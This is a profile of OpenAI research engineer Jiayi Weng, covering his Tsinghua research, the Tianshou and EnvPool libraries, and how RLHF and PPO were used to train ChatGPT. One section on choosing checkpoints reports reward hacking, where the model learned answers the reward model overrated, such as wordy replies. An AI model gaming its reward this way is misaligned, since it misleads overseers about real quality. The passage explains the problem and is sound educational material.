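# Jiayi Weng (翁家翌): from Tsinghua and Tianshou to OpenAI post-training

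## Education and early research, 2016 to 2022

Jiayi Weng (翁家翌) is a research engineer at OpenAI. He joined in July 2022 and works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts towards the actions that scored well. He has left more of a public record than most engineers who build a company's internal software, mostly because he published so much before joining: two open-source RL tools (Tianshou and EnvPool), several papers, his university coursework and his CV. OpenAI also publishes contributor lists for many of its releases, and Weng lists ten pieces of OpenAI work on his website, from ChatGPT to GPT-5. In January 2026, the Chinese-language WhynotTV Podcast released a two-hour interview with him.

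### The reinforcement learning loop

One example is Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. The game is the *environment*. At every step it returns an observation, here the last few frames of the screen, because one frame alone would not show which way the ball is moving. The *policy*, usually a neural network, turns that observation into a probability for each action (up, down or stay). The program picks an action, the game advances, and the environment returns a reward. The reward is 0 at nearly every step, +1 when the opponent misses the ball, and −1 when the learner does.

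The zeroes make the update difficult because nothing marks the move that won the point. The usual remedy is to credit each action with the rewards that followed it, discounted by how long they took to arrive: R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a point won 60 steps later still counts for about 0.55. Many algorithms also train the network to predict R_t from the current state alone. The difference between R_t and this prediction, V(s_t), is the *advantage*: A_t = R_t − V(s_t). The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it turned out better than expected, and less likely if its advantage is negative. Then the loop starts again with a slightly different policy.

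Weng's definition is looser. In *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made English transcript of part of the interview, he describes a cycle of modeling an environment, getting feedback from it, and using that feedback to keep improving.

RL infrastructure is the software that runs this cycle. It runs many copies of the game, passes their observations to the network in batches, stores the results, computes the updates and logs the scores. In small tasks like Pong, the network takes little compute to run, so the environment is the bottleneck, as Weng says in the same interview.

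### Tsinghua, Montreal, Pittsburgh, Singapore

Weng entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in August 2016 and graduated in July 2020. A student CV he wrote around November 2019 covers most of those years. A later résumé in Weng's name adds a master's degree in Computational Data Science, on the systems track, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His GitHub profile, as copied by ecosyste.ms, also lists the programme ("Second year in MCDS@CMU").

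| Dates | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 – Jul 2020 | Tsinghua University | Bachelor's degree in computer science and technology |
| May – Oct 2017 | BioCAD group, Tsinghua | Design software for microfluidic chips |
| Mar – Jun 2018 | SenseTime, an AI company | Noise reduction for photographs |
| Mar 2018 – Jun 2020 | TSAIL group, Tsinghua | Reinforcement learning |
| Jul – Oct 2019 | Mila, Montreal | Language models |
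| Aug 2020 – May 2022 | Carnegie Mellon University | Master's degree |
| May – Sep 2021 | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | EnvPool |

He came to research from competitive programming. In September 2017 he had the highest score among 6,414 people in a China Computer Federation programming exam, and he set seven problems for student contests and training camps. His first published research, which did not use machine learning, began in June 2017 as a heuristic he wrote for a programming course. It addressed *escape routing*, the problem of leading channels from the inside of a chip to its edge without crossing. Weng used hand-written rules where earlier methods had treated the task as a network-flow problem, a general kind of optimisation. He developed the idea further in the BioCAD group, and by his account the published version, URBER (2018), ran between 600 and 340,000 times faster than earlier proposals.

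In March 2018 he joined TSAIL, Tsinghua's Statistical AI and Learning group, to work on RL with Hang Su and Jun Zhu. Part of his work there was on credit assignment, which means determining which earlier action earned a later reward. Weng and six co-authors submitted a manuscript on it in March 2019, and the same seven published a paper on credit assignment for combinatorial optimisation in *Pattern Recognition* in 2022. He also worked on a program that played Doom.

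### A Doom agent with one manager and four workers

ViZDoom is a research platform built on the first-person shooter Doom. A program receives the pixels on the screen and sends back key presses. According to AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* (2018), the agent in that year's single-player track starts in a randomly generated level with monsters, acid, lava and doors, and has to finish as fast as possible. If it dies, it loses its progress, but the clock keeps running. The time counted for each map is capped at five minutes.

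This is hard for the plain loop because the reward comes at the end of a long maze, so a beginner acting at random almost never gets it. It is also hard because a player can hold down several keys at once, so the seven basic actions (move left, right or forward, turn left or right, attack, open a door) give 2⁷ = 128 combinations to choose from at each step.

*Playing FPS Games With Environment-Aware Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Weng, Su et al., 2019) introduced StarNet, a hierarchical reinforcement learning method for first-person shooter games. Shihong Song and Weng were equal first authors, and the paper was an oral presentation at IJCAI, a large AI conference.

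StarNet started from the raw image and used other models to extract information from it for the policy. YOLOv3, an existing object detector, detected enemies and items, and another model estimated depth. A vision network checked whether the agent was running at a wall, and if so, a hand-written rule turned it by a random angle. This is what "environment-aware" in the title refers to.

A two-level hierarchy sat above that. Four *workers* each controlled their own part of the action space: motion, attacking, using tools (such as opening a door with a key) and collecting resources. A *manager* decided which workers should be active by choosing among *options*, each a policy with rules for when it may start and when it stops. Since the workers used different keys, the manager could switch on any subset of the four, giving 2⁴ = 16 combined options. A combination could start only when all its members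 could, and its chance of stopping at any moment was the highest of its members' chances. This let the agent turn and shoot at the same time, as a good human player does.

Dividing a Doom agent by hand was already a common competition tactic, according to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021). In that paper's version, a combat agent plays whenever an enemy is visible and a navigation agent plays otherwise. StarNet's division of labour was also fixed by hand, but its manager learned when to use each part.

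The manager received a reward based only on the game's result, large and positive for finishing, small and negative for dying or running out of time. Workers received the same reward plus an *intrinsic* one for doing their own jobs. The attacking worker earned a reward for shooting with an enemy in view and a penalty for shooting at nothing. The motion worker earned rewards for walking through items and for helping to aim. The team first trained each worker alone and then trained everything together, updating the workers whenever an option ended and the manager at the end of each game. They used advantage actor-critic, which is the A_t calculation described above with a bonus for keeping the policy varied. They stopped after about 600 epochs because performance fell quickly after its peak.

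For the test they generated 100 new maps, twenty at each of five difficulty levels, and counted a failure as the full 300 seconds.

| Agent | Maps finished | Average time, all maps |
|---|---|---|
| StarNet | 100% | 33 s |
| Without intrinsic reward in joint training | 99% | 51 s |
| Without recognition of the exit label | 92% | 104 s |
| DoomNet, a rival entry | 69% | 137 s |
| Without depth perception | 34% | 226 s |
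| FeUdal, an earlier hierarchical method | 23% | 256 s |

DoomNet, which had no hierarchy, was trained end to end with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. FeUdal had a hierarchy but had to choose among all 128 key combinations, which Song and colleagues blamed for its poor performance.

The most telling result is that the agent fails two maps in three without depth perception. Removing the intrinsic reward from joint training makes it fail only one map and take somewhat longer, though this is a milder test because the workers had already learned from intrinsic rewards in their separate training. Much of StarNet's strength seems to have come from the information its designers supplied about walls, enemies and exits, and less from the learning algorithm, which was standard.

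Fifty-one teams submitted 204 agents to the competition, and the organisers ran the four best on ten unseen maps. TSAIL did not come first in their initial ranking. *CIG 2018 Re-evaluation of Track 1* (Wydmuch, 2018) explained that Marek Wydmuch, one of the organisers, had run the group's multiplayer agent by mistake. The correct agent did very well on three maps but timed out on the other seven because it could not get out of the starting room. That result would have earned second place. The team had hard-coded the exit from the room, assuming that the agent always starts right in front of the door, but the organisers' recording program joined each game as a second player, which shifted the agent's starting position slightly to the right.

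Most submissions had trouble with that room. Wydmuch wanted the track to test navigation and exploration, so he removed the doors and front walls of the starting rooms on six maps and ran the four finalists again. This time TSAIL won with a total of 25.34 minutes, against 29.86 for DoomNet and 31.54 for another Tsinghua team, VIPLAB.

StarNet did win, but by less than the paper suggests. Song and colleagues report the best record on eight of the ten maps, but AIcrowd's table of times shows that all four finalists ran out of time on three of those eight. StarNet was fastest outright on five. It finished seven maps, compared with five each for DoomNet and VIPLAB, but this was well short of its perfect score on the team's own test maps. Song and colleagues describe the competition maps as "more difficult", while on the competition page they are called "easy". When Wydmuch and Kempka first announced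 the results in *CIG 2018 Competition Results* (2018), they wrote that the single-player track "seems tougher for now" than the multiplayer one.

### The summer at Mila

Weng was a visiting student from July to October 2019 at Mila, the Montreal institute then led by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. He worked with Bengio and Min Lin on the *consciousness prior*, which Bengio had proposed in 2017. The idea is that conscious thought holds only a few abstract concepts at a time, yet a statement linking so few concepts can still be very informative about the world ("if I drop the glass, it will break"). A learning system with the same limit might therefore form cleaner concepts.

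Weng contributed a model he called the Rule-Transformer. A Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, uses *attention* to set how much each part of the input influences each part of the output. Weng combined the consciousness prior with ideas from programming languages and added a new mechanism, Rule-Attention, to both the encoder, which reads the input, and the decoder, which writes the output. He was aiming for *disentanglement*, meaning that separate factors in the data end up in separate parts of the model. He tried the model on language modelling, translation, natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and imitation learning across several tasks. His CV lists no scores, and none of the five papers on his site comes from the project, so there is little basis for judging how well the model worked.

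In the summer of 2021, between his two years at Carnegie Mellon, Weng worked under Lin at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, where they built EnvPool, a program for running many game environments at once. A year later he went into industry instead of starting a doctorate.

### Coursework and visa appointments

Weng also continued to share his work publicly while doing research. He put his Tsinghua coursework in a GitHub repository, which had apparently collected 404 stars (the site's bookmarks) by November 2019, while he was still an undergraduate. He published his graphics project separately. It contains a renderer that traces simulated light through a scene and uses his own method to find where a ray meets a surface made by rotating a curve. In 2024 the project had 186 stars, and a Python script he shared for downloading every file from Tsinghua's course website had 280, though it was useful only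 to people with a Tsinghua login. He also posted his slides on competitive programming.

For a network security class in January 2018, Weng tested the logins of the campus websites and found a serious weakness that affected all of them. By his account, the university then upgraded the whole network.

The tool that reached furthest beyond the campus was tuixue.online, a tracker for US visa appointments. Applicants need an interview at an embassy or consulate, and the earliest available date varies by post and keeps changing. Weng's program collected these dates on one public page so that applicants didn't have to keep checking for themselves. The code had 785 stars on GitHub in 2024, but stars are a poor measure of how many people used the site, since someone looking for a visa slot has no reason to bookmark the source code. A better hint is that tuixue's server apparently went down several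 times from overload, which comes up in the 2026 interview when Weng recalls users overloading OpenAI's servers after the launch of ChatGPT. (*Tuixue* means "to drop out of school", and the machine transcript confusingly translates the name literally.) Weng attributes that kind of growth to word of mouth.

In the notes to the WhynotTV Podcast's *翁家翌* episode, the host writes that Weng did all this to break *xinxi cha*, the information gap between people who happen to have the right materials and people who don't. The host adds that Weng regards making tools as a form of charity and wanted impact more than applause. This account was written years later, so it has probably been tidied somewhat in hindsight. But it fits with Weng's student CV, which shows that from November 2016 to June 2018 he spent one evening a week answering other students' questions about calculus, linear algebra and programming,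 131 hours in all.

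## How Tianshou and EnvPool work

Tianshou is a library of reinforcement learning algorithms and the code that collects data for them and runs the training. EnvPool only runs environments, but much faster than the usual Python tools.

### One training step in Tianshou

Haosheng Zou, one of Weng's co-authors on StarNet, did the early work on Tianshou (天授) in TensorFlow, Google's framework for neural networks. Weng's 2020 version uses PyTorch, another such framework. The name Tianshou means roughly "bestowed by heaven". According to the README, it refers to how an RL agent learns by interacting with its environment, without a teacher.

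Tianshou's developers thought other RL libraries tended to be complicated, awkward to use or slow. Bugs in RL code are also hard to notice, because the program often still runs and just learns a bit worse, which a bad idea or bad luck can also cause. The library's automatic tests therefore train a full agent with every algorithm and fail if its score is too low.

The README's example is CartPole, a game in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The example uses version 2 of the library, which reorganised the code but kept the main parts. A *vectorised environment* runs ten copies of the game at once. The *collector* passes their ten observations to the policy as one batch, gets ten actions back and plays them. About one action in ten is random, so that the agent also tries moves that the network doesn't yet score highly. The collector puts the results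 in the *replay buffer*, which holds the latest 20,000 steps. Then the *trainer* draws 64 stored steps at random, and the algorithm uses them to update the network once.

The trainer repeats this 1,000 times per epoch, for a total of 10,000 game steps. It plays 100 test games at a time to check progress. It stops when the average score is high enough or after ten epochs.

The algorithm in this example is DQN (deep Q-network). It trains the network to predict Q(s, a), the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent can then choose the action with the highest prediction. For each stored step, DQN computes a target from three real rewards and one prediction:

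y_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + γ³ max_a Q(s_{t+3}, a)

CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the example uses γ = 0.9, so the three rewards come to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the network estimates the value of the best action three steps later at, say, 8, the last term adds 0.729 × 8 ≈ 5.83, for a target of 8.54. The update moves the prediction for the original action towards 8.54. The Q in the target comes from an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes only every 320 updates so that the target doesn't move with every update.

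Very little of this is specific to DQN. Adding a new algorithm takes only two functions, one that prepares a batch of data and one that updates the network with it. For DQN, the preparation step computes the targets above. An actor-critic method like StarNet's would compute the advantage A_t instead. The environments, collector and logging can stay the same, so a researcher comparing two algorithms can be fairly confident that any difference in results comes from the algorithms.

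Swapping in an algorithm from a different family also means changing the trainer's settings. PPO has to learn from games that its current policy has just played, so its trainer throws data away after use instead of keeping 20,000 old steps. Offline algorithms learn from a fixed dataset and don't play at all during training. Tianshou has a separate base class for each of these families.

### Twenty algorithms and a benchmark

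*Tianshou* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, reports more than 20 algorithms behind this interface. It benchmarks eight of them, including PPO, on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of simple robots such as a four-legged "Ant". The 2021 preprint covers nine MuJoCo tasks with ten random seeds each. The repeats matter because two RL runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different scores.

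The paper's abstract describes the results as state-of-the-art, while the README says they match or beat most existing benchmarks. The README's milder claim is probably more reliable, since such scores depend heavily on how carefully someone tuned the settings.

Weng and Huayu Chen contributed equally to the paper. Chen seems to have maintained the benchmark, since Tianshou's *Releases* credit Chen with updates to the benchmark's web page and experiment details.

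According to an early slide deck, Tianshou (2020), CartPole took about 10 seconds to learn, and DQN learned Pong in half an hour on one machine, scoring +20 out of a possible 21. Atari games ran at about 3,000 steps per second. If environments were slow or uneven in speed, the user could tell Tianshou to wait for only some of them, or only for a set time, before continuing. Weng built EnvPool around the same idea a year later.

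### Why the games were the slow part

A graphics card can run a small neural network that plays Atari games on a batch of screens at once, but the games run on CPU cores.

In *EnvPool*, Weng, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters. They trained an existing PPO program from CleanRL, a collection of simple RL implementations, on eight copies of the Atari game Breakout. Training took 200 minutes when the copies ran one after another in Python, and about 73 minutes with EnvPool and the same settings. Only the game-running code had changed, so running the games must have accounted for at least 127 of the original 200 minutes.

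The usual remedy was to give each game its own Python process, which gets around the lock that stops two threads of the same program from executing Python code at once. In *ENVPOOL*, a set of slides in Chinese, Weng (2021) lists the drawbacks of this approach. The processor loses time switching between processes, data has to travel between them, and Python itself is slow. Each observation also needs copying twice, once out of the worker process and once into the batch for the network.

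### Threads and queues

EnvPool does this work in C++, with only a thin layer of Python on top. It splits the ordinary `step` function, which sends actions and waits for the results, into two functions, `send` and `recv`.

`send` puts a batch of actions in an *action queue* and returns immediately. A fixed pool of threads, usually no more than one per processor core, takes actions from the queue. Each thread runs one game for one step and then picks up the next action. EnvPool can also tie each thread to a particular core, which reduces context switching.

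When a game finishes its step, the thread writes the observation and reward into the next free slot of a *state queue*. EnvPool divides this queue into blocks and allocates their memory in advance. Once a block is full, `recv` returns it to Python as a batch, so neither copy is needed. The threads claim slots in the queues by advancing a shared counter, which is much quicker than locking the queues.

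EnvPool runs N games, and each block has M slots. If M equals N, EnvPool waits for every game, as the older tools did. If M is smaller, `recv` returns the first M results and the remaining games keep running in the background. Each result includes the number of its game, because the results may not come from the games that just received actions.

In a made-up example, eight games run on eight threads and the policy chooses actions instantly. Seven games need 1 millisecond per step, but the eighth is loading a new level and needs 10. A synchronous program waits for all eight, so after 10 milliseconds it has 8 results. With M = 4, the first four results come back after 1 millisecond, and the policy sends those games their next actions. Without waiting for the slow game, the program gets another four results every millisecond, so after 10 milliseconds it has ten batches, or 40 results.

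The slow game now supplies at most one result in 40 instead of one in eight. This evens out over time if every game is sometimes slow, but if some games were always slower, the network would get less training data from them. Weng and colleagues also warn that running many more games than M can make learning less efficient per game step. They recommend two to three games per thread, and they write that returning partial batches was first proposed in Tianshou.

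### Speed tests

Weng tested the engine on its own, with random actions and no network, on Pong and MuJoCo's Ant. The table gives speeds in thousands of frames per second for Pong, then in thousands of physics steps per second for Ant.

| Method | Laptop, 12 cores | Workstation, 32 cores | Nvidia DGX-A100, 256 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game after another | 5 / 13 | 8 / 20 | 5 / 12 |
| Python subprocesses | 16 / 37 | 48 / 105 | 72 / 164 |
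| Sample Factory | 28 / 63 | 139 / 309 | 707 / 1,573 |
| EnvPool, synchronous | 37 / 67 | 134 / 381 | 428 / 950 |
| EnvPool, asynchronous | 49 / 105 | 200 / 582 | 1,070 / 3,134 |

On the laptop, EnvPool was 2.8 times as fast as Python subprocesses for MuJoCo, which is the figure in the paper's abstract, and 3.1 times as fast for Atari. On the DGX-A100, a large server, it was about 15 times as fast for Atari and 19 times for MuJoCo. The server figures come from running a separate copy of EnvPool on each of the machine's eight groups of cores, so that every core used memory close to it. Each Atari action covers four frames, so a million frames is 250,000 decisions.

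The subprocess method barely benefits from a bigger machine. According to EnvPool's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the subprocess method ran Atari slightly slower on a 96-core machine than on the 32-core workstation.

Sample Factory was the fastest general-purpose rival at the time. In asynchronous mode, EnvPool was faster on every machine, though on the server it was only 1.5 times as fast for Atari and 2 times as fast for MuJoCo. In synchronous mode, it was well behind Sample Factory on the server. Sample Factory is fast because of a design that works only asynchronously and ties users to its own training system, whereas EnvPool could be used with the libraries people already had.

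How much EnvPool speeds up real training depends on how much of the time is spent running the games. In his 2021 slides, Weng reports a Tianshou run of Pong with eight games on a laptop. It took 2:10 with Python subprocesses that shared memory and 1:42 with synchronous EnvPool, about a fifth less.

### The five-minute runs

In the best-known results, agents learned Pong and Ant in about five minutes each on a laptop with a good graphics card. These runs used rl_games, an RL library by Denys Makoviichuk and Viktor Makoviychuk. OpenAI's older Baselines code needed 100 minutes for Pong, and after 20 minutes on Ant it had reached a score of only 2,000.

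EnvPool was only part of the reason the runs were fast. They played 64 games at once, where Baselines used eight for Pong and one for Ant, and their settings had been tuned through a lot of trial and error. With the original PPO settings for MuJoCo, the program made 320 updates on each batch of data, and after the first update the data already came from an outdated policy. With 64 games, it could collect fresh data quickly and make fewer updates on each batch. It needed more game steps to learn the same amount, but each step now took little time. The Breakout comparison is a better measure of EnvPool's own effect.

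The results for Humanoid, a task in which a simulated human body learns to run, show the same mixture. Established implementations of SAC, another of Tianshou's eight benchmarked algorithms, took three to four hours to reach a score of 5,000. Weng and colleagues cite Tianshou as one of these implementations. The rl_games version used EnvPool, PPO and its own tuned settings, and passed 10,000 in 15 minutes.

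### Credit and limits

According to the contribution list in the EnvPool paper, Weng and Min Lin designed and built the core. Weng also wrote the Atari, ViZDoom and classic control environments himself, and worked with others on MuJoCo, the DeepMind Control Suite and Box2D. Lin and Zhongwen Xu led the project from the start, with Shuicheng Yan as adviser. Shengyi Huang was the first to show that EnvPool sped up full training runs. Huang, Makoviichuk, Makoviychuk and Zichen Liu ran the training experiments, so the five-minute results are mostly theirs.

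EnvPool's main limit is that it can't speed up an environment written in Python unless someone first rewrites it in C++. Many popular games and simulators already use C or C++, so connecting them is fairly easy. Simulators that run entirely on graphics cards, such as Brax and Isaac Gym, can be faster than EnvPool, but they require rewriting the environment as pure matrix arithmetic, which rules out ordinary video games.

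### Who maintains them now

Weng began winding down his work on Tianshou in August 2022, a month after joining OpenAI. In *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure*, he explains that the library was still aimed at "toy benchmarks" and that he wanted to spend his time on something more meaningful, such as OpenAI's internal RL infrastructure. The benchmarks were Atari and MuJoCo, which academic RL researchers were still competing on. With language models, the bottleneck is the model rather than the environment, which may be just a prompt.

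Weng left Tianshou gradually. When version 1.0.0 came out in March 2024, he was still helping to coordinate the project and had reviewed most of the changes. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, took over development with that release and promised long-term support. A later copy of Tianshou's *Releases* shows that the institute also produced version 2.0.0, a complete redesign, in December 2025, and that a maintenance release followed in April 2026.

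Weng came back to EnvPool, although the same objection could apply to it, since it was built for the same benchmarks. ecosyste.ms lists him as the publisher of version 0.8.4, after which the project had little activity for a couple of years. EnvPool's *Comparing changes* (2026) shows 12 changes on 23 and 24 March 2026, all by Weng. Several fixed old bugs that users had reported, including one where resetting an Atari or Doom game could continue the old game instead of starting a new one. He then used EnvPool as the starting point for the experiments in his May 2026 essay.

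By November 2026 EnvPool ran on macOS and Windows and included Google Research Football and grid worlds, all of which were on the 2022 paper's list of future work. Environments must still be written in C++, but the project has done much more of the rewriting itself. For MyoSuite, a set of 398 tasks, EnvPool's *MyoSuite* page describes a version written entirely in C++, with the original Python package used only for tests and documentation.

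Tianshou is far better known than EnvPool. It had 11,056 GitHub stars in spring 2026, according to SourcePulse's *tianshou by thu-ml* page, up from 8,667 in mid-2025 on Snyk's *tianshou* page. GitPulse's *sail-sg / envpool* page listed 1,429 stars for EnvPool.

Downloads are much closer. Tianshou had 20,103 a week in spring 2026, according to depscope's *tianshou* page, and EnvPool had 90,568 over 30 days in November, according to pepy.tech's *envpool* page. The comparable figure for TorchRL, another PyTorch library for RL, is 152,946 on pepy.tech's *torchrl* page. About a third of EnvPool's 514,501 downloads to date came in the latest quarter, so its use has clearly picked up since the revival. It is much less clear how many people those downloads represent, because the count includes automated test systems, which may download the package again on every run, and almost half of that quarter's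 downloads were of a single older version, 1.2.4.

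## Building reinforcement learning systems at OpenAI

### Industry instead of a doctorate

Weng didn't consider a doctorate when he was looking for a job. In *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure*, he calls a doctorate a waste of life for anyone who already wants to work in industry. He planned to use a master's degree to get into industry and to do something that would make a company pick him over applicants with doctorates. He also thought a professor's life would be boring, with too much time spent raising money. He may not have planned this from the start, since the WhynotTV Podcast episode includes a chapter on a setback in his applications to study abroad.

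Weng quotes a colleague, who has a research background in RL and built a well-known RL framework, as saying that it is harder to teach a researcher engineering than to teach an engineer research. Weng isn't very interested in doing research himself and prefers to "sell shovels", meaning he builds the tools and other people write the papers.

In 2025, Weng advised students to go into industry as soon as possible, because demand for their skills may have passed by the time they finish a doctorate. He suggested they find out what AI labs need, which he thinks is still infrastructure, and get experience that matches. This advice is for people who want to work at an AI lab, and Weng himself isn't a clear example of someone who got in through engineering alone. He had published research as well as building Tianshou and EnvPool, and he says he was trying to meet both research and engineering standards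 at the time.

Weng interviewed with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. In July 2022 he joined Schulman's RL team as roughly the company's 280th employee. OpenAI did not yet use the term "post-training" for everything done to a language model after it has learned from large amounts of text.

### How RLHF works

Conversation has no built-in score like the +1 in Pong, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to supply one.

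The process starts with a language model that has already learned from examples of good conversations. According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT (2022), the company then took conversations between its human trainers and the chatbot, picked out messages the model had written, and sampled several alternatives to each. The trainers ranked the alternatives by quality.

These rankings train the *reward model*, which reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces a number, r(x, y). The usual method turns the gap between two scores into a prediction of which answer a person would prefer:

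P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the rankings as closely as possible.

Then the reinforcement learning begins. The language model is the policy, and each *token* it writes (a word or part of a word) is an action. It writes an answer, and the reward model scores the whole answer at the end. The aim is to maximise

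J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here θ is the set of weights being trained, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which stays fixed. E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from the current model. β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

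Suppose β is 0.1. One answer scores 2 and is now e⁵ (about 150) times as likely as at the start, so it is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Another scores 3 but is now e²⁰ (about 500 million) times as likely, so it is worth only 3 − 2 = 1. Ratios this large are possible because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

OpenAI used this objective to train InstructGPT, its earlier instruction-following model, with an optional term that also trained the model on ordinary text. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

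PPO makes the actual update. For each token, it computes ρ, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. It then maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A

A is the advantage, as in the Pong example, and "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely. The model then writes new answers and the process repeats.

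PPO's limit applies only to a single round, so a model could still drift a long way over hundreds of rounds. The objective therefore also needs the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### GPT-4 first, then ChatGPT

Weng first worked on a successor to WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. The models of 2022 were bad at using the tools that browsing required, so the team settled for conversation, which RLHF could handle.

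The existing PPO software was hard to use. The largest model the team had tried on it was a version of GPT-3.5, and those runs failed several times. OpenAI had a newer training system for GPT-4, and a colleague (probably Greg Brockman, though the machine transcript garbles the name) wrote software that let it do reinforcement learning too. Weng connected the first version of PPO to this newer system and ran it on GPT-4 in about September 2022.

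By his account, RLHF worked on GPT-4 before it worked properly on GPT-3.5, although the public got GPT-3.5 first. The GPT-4 result was a first only for the new system, since OpenAI had already released InstructGPT in January.

Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Liam Fedus then joined the team from Google. Weng credits them with a new way of working, in which the team tried to increase how many experiments it could run in a given time. The interviewer suggests an increase from 30 a week to 300, and Weng more or less agrees, but the figures sound illustrative rather than measured.

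Only Weng's team was working on ChatGPT, which they released on 30 November to collect data from real users. They expected 10,000 or 20,000 people to try it before interest faded, and thought they might shut it down after about five days. Weng had found it somewhat helpful with code and not much else. He seems to have been at NeurIPS, the conference where EnvPool appeared, when he noticed that everyone around him was talking about ChatGPT.

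In the transcript, he describes the growth in users as "an index", but the Chinese word, *zhishu*, also means "exponential", which is surely what he meant. *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview*, written by a listener who heard part of the original, also reports him saying that nobody inside expected ChatGPT to have such an impact. The people who built it saw it as the latest step in a gradual process.

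### Choosing a model by vote

Weng says that the main difficulty with RLHF in 2022 was knowing whether it had worked. A training run produces a series of *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model, and the team had to choose one. The checkpoint with the highest reward may not be the best, because the reward rises and then levels off, while the quality of the answers may rise and then slowly fall.

This is *reward hacking*, where the measured reward goes up without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. The reward model has learned from a limited set of rankings, and RL is very good at finding answers that the reward model overrates. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly because of this kind of over-optimisation.

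The drift penalty slows reward hacking, but it doesn't determine which checkpoint to keep, so the team built tests that sampled answers from each checkpoint and scored them on benchmarks. The scores were noisy, so Weng treated each benchmark as a minimum threshold and gave little weight to differences above it. (The transcript has "tree", probably a mishearing of "threshold".) In the end, people talked to the candidate checkpoints, asked more colleagues to try them, and voted.

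Voting is a sensible check on the reward model, because the voters see the answers the trained model gives. But voters can share the trainers' biases. If both groups like long answers, a wordy checkpoint scores well with the reward model and also wins the vote.

### When the model became the slow part

EnvPool was built to speed up slow environments, but with language models the slow part is generation and training. Weng roughly estimates that supplying a prompt takes a few seconds, while generating answers and training on them takes hundreds or even thousands of seconds if GPUs are scarce. If prompts take 3 seconds of a 300-second step, making them instant saves 1% of the time, while doubling the speed of generation and training saves almost half.

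Those two jobs also use the hardware differently. The model generates an answer one token at a time, but it can train on all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Standard PPO also needs up to four large networks: the policy, the fixed starting model, the reward model, and one that predicts future reward. After each update, the system has to send the new weights to the machines that will generate the next batch.

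Answers differ in length, so a few long ones can hold up the rest, much like EnvPool's slow games. A program can start training before the long answers finish, but then some of its data will come from an outdated policy. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis of this kind of software, focuses on matching the speed of generation to the speed of training.

In agent training, the environment can once again be slow. A coding model, for example, has to run the programs it writes, which requires isolated test environments and ordinary processors. Chen and colleagues discuss the cost of both. Weng considers agent training essentially the same as chat training, with more steps and a more changeable environment. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but a slow environment still matters to an infrastructure engineer.

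### Ten credits

Weng lists these contributions on his website. The years are those of the first release or announcement.

| Release | Year | Role he lists |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2022 | Initial release effort, sixth author |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | RL infrastructure author |
| GPT-4V, which added image input | 2023 | Multimodal RL |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Post-training |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Post-training infrastructure lead |
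| o-series reasoning models | 2024 onwards | Post-training infrastructure |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning, a service for outside developers | 2024 | Core RL infrastructure author |
| Operator, a web-browsing agent | 2025 | Early RL effort |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Post-training |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Post-training infrastructure |

The first two items match OpenAI's credits. He is sixth in the ChatGPT list, but the names around his are in alphabetical order by first name, so his position is little indication of how much he did. The GPT-4 credits list him as an infrastructure author among the core contributors to reinforcement learning and alignment. Weng's résumé links to OpenAI pages for seven of the ten items, but the link for reinforcement fine-tuning goes to a user guide. His role in the last eight items is self-reported.

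Weng says he set out to get his name on OpenAI's blog as many times as possible. He reasoned that an infrastructure engineer gets credit for everything built on the infrastructure, whereas a researcher gets credit for only one project. He built the RL system that the company used to train its chat models, so each major release brought him another credit. He adds that RL is a good layer to work on for this purpose because people who write storage or data-loading code get less recognition.

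The list is therefore good evidence that OpenAI relied on his software for years. It doesn't show how much he worked on any one model, or how much worse the model would have been with different software. OpenAI's credits can also be very broad. At the end of its contributor list for o1, the first o-series model, OpenAI thanks its office and support staff and writes that "everyone at OpenAI has contributed to o1". Weng says that anyone with his knowledge of the system could take over his job.

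### Experiments against ideas

Weng's main professional belief is that ideas are easy to come by, and that a lab's progress depends on how many it can test correctly in a given time. He thinks a lab that fixed all its bugs might not even need to change its algorithms. (The transcript often has "stack" where *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview* has "iteration".)

If each idea independently has a 2% chance of working, a team that tests 30 ideas has a 45% chance of at least one success, and a team that tests 300 has a 99.8% chance. Bugs lower these odds because they use up time and can make a good idea look bad, which leads the researcher to discard it.

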